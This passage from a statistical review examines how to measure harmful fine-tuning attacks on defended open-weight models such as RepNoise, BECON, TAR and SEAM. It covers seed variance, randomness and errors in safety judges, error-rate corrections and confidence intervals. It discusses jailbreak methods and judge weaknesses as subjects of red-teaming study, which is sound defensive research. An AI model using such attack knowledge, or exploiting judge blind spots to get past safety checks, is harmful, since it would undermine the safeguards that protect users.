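RepNoise did better than BECON only with the first seed, the one used in the main results. With each of the other two seeds, BECON did better at both settings. Averaged over all three seeds, BECON's score is about 7 points lower at 20 epochs, and RepNoise is ahead by less than a point at the higher learning rate. RepNoise's scores vary so much across seeds that a confidence interval for its average would be extremely wide.

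The near tie probably makes RepNoise look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues picked these two settings because RepNoise had done well there, so its first scores were probably unusually low. The two later seeds give a fairer comparison because their results didn't influence the choice of settings. On those seeds, RepNoise averages 40.6% at 20 epochs and 44.2% at the higher learning rate, while BECON averages 24.6% and 33.0%.

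The original single-seed results for RepNoise looked suspicious. ASR was 13.0% at the standard learning rate, 9.6% at five times that rate and 54.5% at ten times. It would be strange for a much stronger attack to do less damage, and for then doubling the learning rate to raise ASR nearly sixfold. Replacing the 9.6% with the three-seed average gives 13.0%, 32.7% and 54.5%, which is far more plausible.

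Nguyen and colleagues reran only two settings, which they describe as the ones where RepNoise had outperformed BECON. But their tables show that RepNoise also had the lower ASR after 50 epochs (43.35% against 50.21%) and at the second-highest learning rate (52.36% against 54.79%). The results for these two settings, and for all the settings where BECON had won, still rest on one seed. Given how much RepNoise varies, some of them could easily change.

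The difference in spread between the two defenses is more convincing than the difference in their averages. Three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, and an unusually low first score would exaggerate RepNoise's spread. But RepNoise's scores still vary more when the first seed is excluded. Its other two scores differ by 7.4 points at 20 epochs and 4.0 points at the higher learning rate, while BECON's differ by 0.04 and 0.15 points.

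Response sampling cannot account for RepNoise's spread. With 699 prompts and an attack success rate of about 33%, response sampling adds a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. RepNoise's standard deviations are about eight and eleven times that limit, while BECON's are below it.

BECON's small spread is surprising because these attacks only partly succeeded. In the single-seed results, its ASR rose from 3.4% after 10 epochs to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50, so it was still rising steeply at 20 epochs. For the standard deviation to be only 1.66 points, the runs must have progressed at almost the same speed. On the single-seed curve, one standard deviation in ASR corresponds to about a 6% change in training length. The same kind of estimate for the undefended model in the SEAM experiments gave about a 20% change in learning rate.

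A partly successful attack does not always produce a large spread in ASR across seeds. At the higher learning rate, RepNoise and BECON had almost the same average ASR under the same attack, but RepNoise's standard deviation was about 25 times as large. The spread seems to depend on how a defense works as well as on how successful the attack is.

BECON may be consistent because it makes the gradients on harmful data small near the released weights, which should slow early training. An attack on TAR begins with very large gradients that can destabilize a run. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Doing so would require comparing the gradients across many attack runs on both defenses.

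### SEAM over twenty runs

Wang and colleagues have much more data on SEAM, the defense meant to wreck a model's general ability if someone trains it on harmful data. They ran each of the five attacks twenty times on a SEAM-defended Llama-2-7B as well as the undefended model, and described SEAM's effectiveness as stable. General ability is scored as the average over four standard benchmarks, and the SEAM-defended model scored about 51 before any attack.

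| Learning rate, relative to the weakest | Undefended model: mean harmfulness score | SEAM: harmfulness score, mean ± standard deviation | SEAM: general ability, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 3.1 ± 0.8 | 42.7 ± 0.9 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 1.4 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 25.8 ± 0.7 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 26.6 ± 0.1 |

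Wang and colleagues do not give individual scores, but their means and standard deviations limit how high the worst run could have scored. The largest of *n* numbers can exceed their mean by at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations, however the numbers are distributed, which is about 4.2 for twenty runs. Even at the learning rate where SEAM did worst, no run can have scored higher than about 11. None of the hundred attack runs therefore came close to the harmfulness of the undefended model, which is a much stronger result than an average alone would give.

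At the two highest learning rates, however, the consistent scores are evidence that the model collapses rather than refuses. General ability fell to about 26, which is close to guessing on some of the benchmarks. A model in that state cannot give a useful answer to anything, so its harmfulness score is close to zero in every run. SEAM is designed to cause this collapse.

At the three lower learning rates, the model kept more of its general ability, and its harmfulness scores still varied by only about one point. The scores are stable partly because they are close to zero and have little room to vary. If we rescale the undefended model's 0.9-point spread under the strongest attack, as in the earlier table, we would expect a spread of 0.4 to 0.5 points at these low scores. The observed spreads are about twice that, but still far smaller than those of RepNoise and TAR.

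TAR and SEAM both seem to rely on attacks damaging the model. Attacks on TAR cause this damage with only some seeds, and a gentler start to training avoids most of it, whereas the strongest attacks on SEAM damaged the model in all twenty runs. The difference may come from SEAM's training objective, which pushes the gradients for harmful and harmless data in opposite directions. Any step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else, so the damage would build up throughout the attack instead of depending on the first few steps.

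The SEAM results still call for caution because Wang and colleagues, who developed the defense, ran the tests themselves and did not say what the seed controlled. In the TAR code, changing the seed could leave the data order unchanged, and a similar problem here would make the spread across seeds look too small. The twenty seeds also cover only the attacks that Wang and colleagues chose. SEAM withstood some attacks they adapted to it, but they acknowledge that an attack designed to make the model harmful while preserving its general ability needs further study.

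### Most of these runs attack a single defended model

Qi and colleagues attacked one released RepNoise model and reran the published TAR attacks on one released TAR model. Their results therefore cover variation in the attack seed but not in the defense seed.

This hardly weakens their main conclusion. Rosati et al. and Tamirisa et al. had presented these models as examples of defenses that work, and a few successful attacks on such a model are enough to refute the claim that it resists them. Attacking these specific models is also the relevant test for an open-weight release, because attackers will all start from the same published weights.

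Nguyen and colleagues built their own version of RepNoise with different training data, and its results also varied widely between runs. The instability is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the model that Rosati and colleagues released.

Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they built a new defended model for each of their three seeds or attacked the same one three times. If they built new ones, some of RepNoise's spread could come from differences between the defended models, and BECON's small spread would be more impressive because it would include variation from building the defense as well as from the attack. If they reused one model, BECON's consistency might not hold for another build.

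Wang and colleagues leave the same question open for SEAM. They could build five models with different defense seeds and attack each one four times. This would also take twenty runs per attack, and would show whether the method produces a stable defense every time.

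## How much variation comes from sampled responses and from the judge?

Part of the spread between attack runs comes from the scoring, which would vary even across repeated tests of a single attacked model. When Fraser and colleagues scored the same models five times each at temperature 0.7, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Given one prompt asking for abuse aimed at Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one response and wrote the abuse in another.

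The wider gap is what we would expect if fine-tuning makes refusals less certain. Suppose the model gives a harmful response to prompt *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and answers each of *n* prompts once. Over repeated scorings of the same model on the same prompts,

variance of ASR = [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + … + *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)] / *n*².

A prompt that the model always refuses, or always answers, adds nothing to this sum, while a prompt with a 50% chance adds the most. Two models with an ASR of 50% can therefore have scores that vary by different amounts when scoring is repeated. If one model always complies with 220 of the 440 prompts and always refuses the rest, its ASR is the same every time. If another has a 50% chance of complying with each prompt, its ASR has a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

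Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise, but only up to a point. With *k* responses to each prompt, the squared standard error is

[variance of *pᵢ* across prompts + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *k*] / *n*.

If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error for 440 prompts is 2.4 points with one response each and 1.6 points with five. It can't fall below 1.4 points however many responses the team samples, because the 440 prompts are also a sample. With one response per prompt, the usual formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) already includes the variation from sampling both prompts and responses, so adding a separate term for responses would count that variation twice.

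### Random verdicts

A judge that runs above temperature zero also adds noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured this noise for prompt-based jailbreaks, without fine-tuning. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open models, using two sizes of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. They collected up to ten verdicts per response and counted a jailbreak as successful only if every verdict was "harmful".

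Using ten judge verdicts instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. With the judge at temperature zero, both gave the same ASR, so the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to 1 lowered ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for a multi-turn attack under the ten-verdict rule.

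Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates how often attacks succeed, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can only lower the score. If a judge labels a response harmful 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. If responses judged harmful at temperature zero had a 91% chance of getting each further harmful verdict, that would be enough to explain the fall from 86% to 32%. One verdict per response, averaged over many prompts, is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge labels responses harmful. A team that wants less noise can average several verdicts instead of requiring them to agree.

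The effect of the judge's temperature also depends on the responses being judged. A response with a 70% probability of the label "harmful" always gets that label at temperature 0, but only 70% of the time at temperature 1. A response with a 10% probability never gets it at temperature 0, but does 10% of the time at temperature 1. Successful jailbreaks mostly produce responses that look harmful, so sampling the label at temperature 1 lowers their score. A well-defended model mostly refuses, so the same sampling could make it look more harmful.

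Monteuuis and colleagues also varied how the attacks select prompts. Jailbreak searches normally accept a prompt after one harmful verdict. Requiring ten harmful results in a row raised ASR under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points, because the stricter search dropped prompts that had worked once by luck. Changing the attacked model's temperature had less effect, at most 18 points and in no consistent direction.

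These figures are rough. The paper gives the size of the prompt set as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. If it is ten, a single changed result moves a run's ASR by ten percentage points.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of this noise when a team runs the judge itself, but may not when the team uses a commercial service. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero, and the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. One-word verdicts should vary less than these longer answers, and a team can check this by scoring the same responses twice.

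### How often judges are wrong

A perfectly repeatable judge can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels, again for prompt-based jailbreaks, using five attacks on four open models and 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. People graded 6,642 responses that a first judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant harmful, they rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful.

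They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges scored close to that. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Moving the cutoff between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. It was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

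These results probably make judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already scored every response in the test as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It had misjudged all the harmless responses in the test, so other judges were likely to misjudge them too. People did not label the responses that StrongREJECT scored as harmless, so the study can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

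Judge errors also changed which attack looked strongest. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

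Evaluations of fine-tuning attacks usually score one response per prompt, so false alarms do not build up in this way. But a similar problem could arise when a team tries many attack settings and keeps the highest-scoring one, since some settings may produce text that the judge tends to misclassify.

### The same responses under eight evaluators

Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, 520 each from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The responses came from a prompt-based jailbreak that adds an optimized string of text to each request. One of the researchers labelled all the responses following a written guideline and found 48 harmful, an ASR of 4.6%.

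| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Resulting ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3 |
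| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |

A judge can get the ASR right while misclassifying many responses. GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale matched the human ASR exactly, but only because it missed 16 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation's ASR was only one point too high, even though it missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses. These errors happened to cancel on this set of responses, and there's no reason to expect that at a different ASR.

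The results were further apart for a single model. On the Llama-3 responses, ASR was 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation and 5.0% with human labels. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-3 with the HarmBench classifier, at 4.4%, but less vulnerable with OpenAI Moderation, at 3.5%. ASR hardly differed between the two models with human labels.

The cutoff can also change the ASR. With GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale, counting grades of 3 and above gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. The stricter rule comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. On the 0–10 scale, ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff Wan and colleagues tried, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10.

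Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators measure different things. Searching for refusal phrases measures whether the model refused, while other evaluators require content that could cause harm. For example, Fraser and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for political insults with a vague remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, though a separate tool gave it a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1. Other disagreements come from errors. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of the Llama-3 responses, and 32 of these contained a refusal phrase. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

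Large differences between attacks remained when the evaluator changed. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes a model's internal representation of refusal, and all eight evaluators scored it at least 58 points above the prompt-based jailbreak. The human labels come from one person, so they reflect one careful standard among several possible ones.

### Two judges of the same defended models

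Hossain and colleagues used two versions of StrongREJECT to score models that had been attacked through fine-tuning. One gives GPT-4o-mini a grading rubric, and the other is a smaller Gemma model trained to reproduce the rubric's overall scores. The table shows average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, across their malicious attacks. It includes CRL, a defense that trains a model to group its representations of harmful prompts together.

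| Released model, after attack | Rubric with GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | at most 0.62 | 0.41 |

TAR's average harmfulness under the rubric can't exceed 0.62, because the attacked TAR model still refused 38% of the time, and a refusal scores zero while any other response scores at most 1. The undefended model refused 10% of the time. TAR therefore lowers average harmfulness by at least 0.23 under the rubric, compared with 0.35 under the Gemma judge. The benefit is sizeable under both judges, but these figures don't show which judge gives the larger one.

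The same paper gives a rubric average of 0.79 for TAR, against 0.85 undefended. The drop in TAR's benefit from 0.35 to 0.06 reflects a change of model as well as a change of judge, because Hossain and colleagues built the defended model with their own version of TAR.

CRL gives a cleaner comparison because both averages are available for the released model. It has no benefit under the rubric and a benefit of 0.06 under the Gemma judge. Although the Gemma judge was trained to imitate the rubric, its scores are 0.09 lower than the rubric's for the undefended model and 0.15 lower for CRL. If its scores were lower by the same amount for every model, the difference would cancel when we compare a defense with its baseline. A small benefit under one judge is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

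### Correcting for known error rates

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of error, we can estimate the true ASR. Let *A* be the true ASR and *J* the ASR according to the judge. The false positive rate *f* is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, and the false negative rate *m* is the share of harmful responses that it misses. The judge flags a share 1 − *m* of the harmful responses and a share *f* of the harmless ones, so

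*J* = *A*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *A*)*f*.

Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*J* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges in general. It works only if *m* + *f* is below 1, meaning the judge must do better than guessing.

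Suppose a judge with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% flags 38% of 440 responses. The corrected ASR is (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 40%. The errors nearly cancel, so the correction raises the estimate by only two points.

The interval changes much more. The raw 95% interval runs from 33.5% to 42.5%. The correction divides by 0.70, which stretches the sampling error along with everything else, so even with perfectly known error rates the interval becomes 33.5% to 46.5%. In practice a team has to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the responses. With *n₀* harmless and *n₁* harmful responses in that labelled sample, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

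variance of *A* = [*J*(1 − *J*)/*n* + (1 − *A*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n₀* + *A*² *m*(1 − *m*)/*n₁*] / (1 − *m* − *f*)².

With 100 labelled responses of each type, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 49%. This is twice as wide as the raw interval, which leaves out the judge's errors. Testing the model on more prompts shrinks only the first term.

The correction also matters when comparing models. If the judge has the same error rates on both, subtracting one equation from the other gives

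judged difference = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true difference.

With the error rates in this example, a defense that truly lowers ASR by 10 points appears to lower it by only 7.

False alarms matter most when ASR is low, as it should be under a successful defense. In Wan and colleagues' data, searching for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless responses. If a defended model had a judged ASR of 2% and the same false positive rate applied, the formula would give a negative estimate, which Lee and colleagues set to zero. In that case, every flagged response could be a false alarm, and we could learn very little from the data about how often the model is truly harmful.

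### Error rates from one model may not fit another

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused, which avoids slow relabelling, if the errors depend only on whether a response is truly harmful. If they also depend on the model, reusing them can make the estimate worse. In Wan and colleagues' results, the HarmBench classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 but 16 of 26 from Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. Correcting the Llama-3 result with the Llama-2 error rates changes its ASR from 1.9% to 0.9%, which is further from the 5.0% found with human labels.

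Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on ordinary exam questions. When one judge marked two models' biology answers, 1 − *m* − *f* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one of the biology comparisons, using a single set of error rates for both models made the better model look clearly worse. The correction divides by 1 − *m* − *f*, so the smaller this quantity is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

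The mismatch could be especially large between an undefended model and a defended one, because developers mostly train and check judges on fluent text, and some defended models produce badly damaged text. A judge that looks for refusal phrases will count gibberish as harmful because it contains no refusal, while one that looks for specific and convincing instructions will probably count it as harmless. Verdicts on partly damaged text are harder to predict, because the text may contain alarming words without useful content, or useful content in a form the judge doesn't recognize.

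Hossain and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they measured general ability. Their usual grader looked for a letter answer to each multiple-choice question. It agreed with a language model grader 98.4% of the time across all the models they checked, but it made a large error on TAR, the one model whose responses were unusual. Even before any attack, TAR gave no letter in 22% of its responses and often wrote out the chosen option instead. The usual grader scored it at 18%, while the language model grader scored it at 24%.

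Schwinn and colleagues tested no defenses, but they warn that defenses which make models produce meaningless text could mislead judges even more. None of the studies discussed here compared a judge's labels with human labels on defended models after harmful fine-tuning, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The safest solution is to label a random sample of responses from each attacked model. A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels on that sample and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise:

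estimated ASR = human ASR on the sample + *λ* × (judged ASR on all responses − judged ASR on the sample),

where *λ* is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is uninformative, *λ* should be near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In simulations by Fiedler, this method's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about 95% of the time, even when the judge's error rates differed between them.

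Human labelling is feasible for a small number of attacked models. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a fairly inaccurate judge and a very large set of judged responses, about 200 human labels gave a 95% interval 10 points wide. Estimating results for both a defended and an undefended model at that precision would take about 400 labels, and the interval for the difference between them would be wider than 10 points.

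## How is a confidence interval built from several attack runs?

Labelling more responses gives a more precise ASR for one attacked model. A confidence interval for a defense's average ASR also has to account for variation between attack seeds, and often between defense seeds.

Suppose a team builds *d* defended models from different defense seeds and carries out *r* attack runs in total, divided evenly among those models. Every attacked model answers the same *n* prompts *k* times each, and each response gets one verdict. If the sources of variation are independent,

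variance of mean ASR = defense-seed variance / *d* + attack-seed variance / *r* + prompt variance / *n* + response variance / (*r* × *n* × *k*).

- Defense-seed variance: how much defended models differ in their average ASR over all possible attack seeds.
- Attack-seed variance: the square of the run-to-run spread for attacks on one defended model.
- Prompt variance: how much prompts differ in how often they draw a harmful response. Extra runs do not reduce this term, because every run uses the same prompts.
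- Response variance: the randomness left in a single verdict, from response sampling and the judge. It also includes any tendency of one run to break refusals on some prompts and another run on others, though extra responses from the same run can't average that part out.

The last two terms match the split between prompts and responses that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes for a single model. The first two terms add the randomness of training.

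The numbers of prompts and responses appear only in the last two terms, so increasing them can't reduce the variance below defense-seed variance / *d* + attack-seed variance / *r*.

The table illustrates this with a hypothetical defense. It assumes that the standard deviation is 5 points between defended models and 10 points between attack runs, and that the prompts' chances of getting a harmful response are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 5 points are a guess, since none of the studies discussed so far measured the spread between defended models separately.

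| Defended models | Attack runs in total | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error of mean ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 440 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 4,400 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 440 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 440 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 440 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 440 | 1 | 3.3 |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by only 0.2 points. Attacking five defended models once each gives a slightly better estimate than attacking one model fifty times.

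A claim about one released model doesn't need the defense-seed term, and dropping it lowers the standard error in the first row from 6.9 to 4.8 points. We could also drop the prompt term if we cared only about those 440 prompts, but we usually care about harmful requests in general.

A small pilot study can supply the variances. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) takes this approach with language model judges, using generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics. It estimates each source of variance once, then calculates how precise the average would be with other numbers of prompts, models or runs. To separate defense-seed variance from attack-seed variance, the pilot needs at least two defended models with at least two attacks on each.

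The formula leaves out systematic error, such as a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, differences in judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score under its default setup.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of response sampling, but it may not make the average more precise. Miller considers a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so it stays the same, and sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce the error.

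### Prompts from one run are not separate runs

The most common mistake is to calculate an interval from the prompts alone and treat it as an interval for the defense. With 440 prompts and an ASR between about 25% and 75%, the usual formula

1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / 440)

gives a margin of 4 to 5 points. The run-to-run spread appears nowhere in the formula, so the margin is the same whether another seed would change the ASR by one point or by thirty.

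In the seed check that Nguyen and colleagues ran on RepNoise and BECON, RepNoise's first run at 20 epochs had an ASR of 15.74% on 699 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 13.0% to 18.4%. Both later seeds gave scores far above that range. The interval described the first attacked model reasonably well but was nearly useless for predicting the result of another attack.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, counting related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of one million. All the packets share one seed and one network layout, so the student has only one independent result. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to a single number and calculating the interval from those numbers.

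A confidence interval is still too narrow if it pools the verdicts from several runs and treats them as independent. RepNoise's three runs produced 2,097 verdicts, which would give a margin of error of only 2.0 percentage points if they were independent. But the three ASRs differ so much that the 2,097 verdicts estimate the average ASR about as precisely as 30 independent verdicts would. More prompts would barely improve that precision, because it depends almost entirely on the number of runs.

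Pseudoreplication can also turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates this by deliberately counting 90 pairs of results as independent when some were two readings of the same trained model. This overstated the effective sample size about tenfold. The average difference stayed the same, but it became statistically significant when it had not been in the proper analysis.

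Prompts can also be related to each other. Miller looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, while the clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each passage, was 1.34. SORRY-Bench similarly groups its prompts into 44 kinds of harm. Clustering matters if those kinds stand for a wider range of harms, but not if they are the only ones of interest.

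We could try to account for seed variance by treating each run as a cluster. With one run, however, the clustered formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because the deviations from the average sum to zero. With three runs, it gives RepNoise a margin of 13.7 points, which is far better than 2.0 but still much too small.

### The intervals for RepNoise and BECON

With only a few runs, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives too narrow an interval. Student's *t* distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

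For RepNoise at 20 epochs, the mean is 32.33% and the standard deviation is 14.84 points, so

32.33 ± 4.30 × 14.84 / √3 = 32.33 ± 36.9.

For BECON, the mean is 25.55% and the standard deviation is 1.66 points, so

25.55 ± 4.30 × 1.66 / √3 = 25.55 ± 4.1.

The RepNoise interval runs from −4.5% to 69.2%, although an ASR can't be negative. The *t* method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric and has no limits. This assumption matters little when the interval is narrow and far from 0% and 100%, as it is for BECON. For RepNoise, the estimate of the spread is very uncertain, and the interval extends equally far on both sides of the average. The negative lower end shows only that three runs are too few to estimate the defense's average ASR.

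Cutting the interval off at zero removes only impossible values, but it doesn't change the upper end. A better option is to convert the average to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit, calculate the *t* interval on that scale and convert the ends back. This gives an interval of about 8% to 72%, which contains only possible values but is still 64 percentage points wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this type of interval for scores between 0 and 1, based on simulations with at least 15 results.

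Both intervals leave out the prompt term, because all three runs presumably used the same 699 prompts. Including it would barely change the interval for RepNoise. For BECON, it would widen the interval to about ±5 points at most, with the two margins combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. This setting was chosen because RepNoise's first score was low, and no interval formula can correct for that choice.

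This table compares the intervals that different methods give for the same six runs.

| Method | RepNoise, 95% interval (%) | BECON, 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,097 verdicts treated as independent | 30.3 to 34.3 | 23.7 to 27.4 |
| Clustered standard error, each run a cluster | 18.6 to 46.0 | 24.0 to 27.1 |
| Bootstrap of the three runs | 15.7 to 44.4 | 24.6 to 27.5 |
| *t* interval | −4.5 to 69.2 | 21.4 to 29.7 |
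| *t* interval on log-odds | 8.1 to 72.0 | 21.6 to 29.9 |

The same approach works when there are several defended models. If a team attacks each model once, the spread between runs includes variation from both seeds, so a *t* interval over the runs accounts for both. If it attacks each of five models four times, it should first average the four runs for each model, then calculate the interval from the five averages.

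### Bootstraps with a few runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it seems well suited to attacks with unpredictable outcomes.

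With three runs, the bootstrap interval is the range from the lowest score to the highest. One in 27 resamples, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest run drawn three times. That is more than the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the interval starts at the lowest score, and for the same reason it ends at the highest. If runs vary symmetrically around their true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the figure is about 84%.

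Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a version of the bootstrap called the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test examples. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, training 25 models for each and testing them on 60 occupations. Resampling both seeds and occupations gave a *p*-value of 0.13, meaning that a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, so leaving out either source of variation made the evidence look stronger than it was.

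The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap applies when there are many seeds and many examples, and three runs are far too few. Resampling the 699 prompts as well as the runs would move the ends of RepNoise's interval by less than a point. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap by default but prefers the *t* interval for fewer than about eight runs. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all the simulations with fewer than 100 results and advises against them at that size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results.

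### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes each level of the experiment separately. In a simple version for attack runs, every run has its own true ASR, and these true values vary around an overall average *θ*:

true ASR of a run ~ Beta(*cθ*, *c*(1 − *θ*)),

where the beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1, and *c* controls how closely the runs agree. The number of harmful responses in each run then follows a binomial distribution, like a count of heads in coin tosses. The run-to-run spread is √(*θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*c* + 1)). In a Bayesian analysis, the team also specifies a prior, which states how plausible different values of *θ* and *c* are before seeing the data.

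Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested a model of this type on simulated scores for groups of related questions. Of the methods they tried, only this model produced intervals that contained the true value at the right rate across sample sizes. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions it used as its prior. In further tests where the data came from different distributions, it generally still did at least as well as the standard methods.

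Their prior would be a poor choice for attack runs. It makes values of *c* near 1 typical and puts the chance that *c* exceeds 10 at less than one in 20,000. At an ASR of 30%, that makes a run-to-run spread below 14 points extremely unlikely. BECON's spread of 1.66 points would require *c* to be about 690, so using this prior unchanged would give BECON a far wider interval than the data justify. Three to five runs provide so little information about the spread that the prior largely determines the interval's width, so the prior should come from earlier measurements of similar attacks.

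Hierarchical models are most useful when a team has a few runs in each of many settings. They can combine information about the spread across settings, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls partial pooling. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tested a simplified version of BECON in the fine-tuning service setting on three task datasets, with three seeds each, and found standard deviations of 1.03, 0.93 and 1.47 points. Separate *t* intervals would have margins of 2.6, 2.3 and 3.7 points. If the true spread is the same for all three datasets, averaging the variances gives a single estimate based on nine runs, and every margin falls to about 1.6 points. A hierarchical model would instead move the three estimates of spread toward each other without forcing them to be equal.

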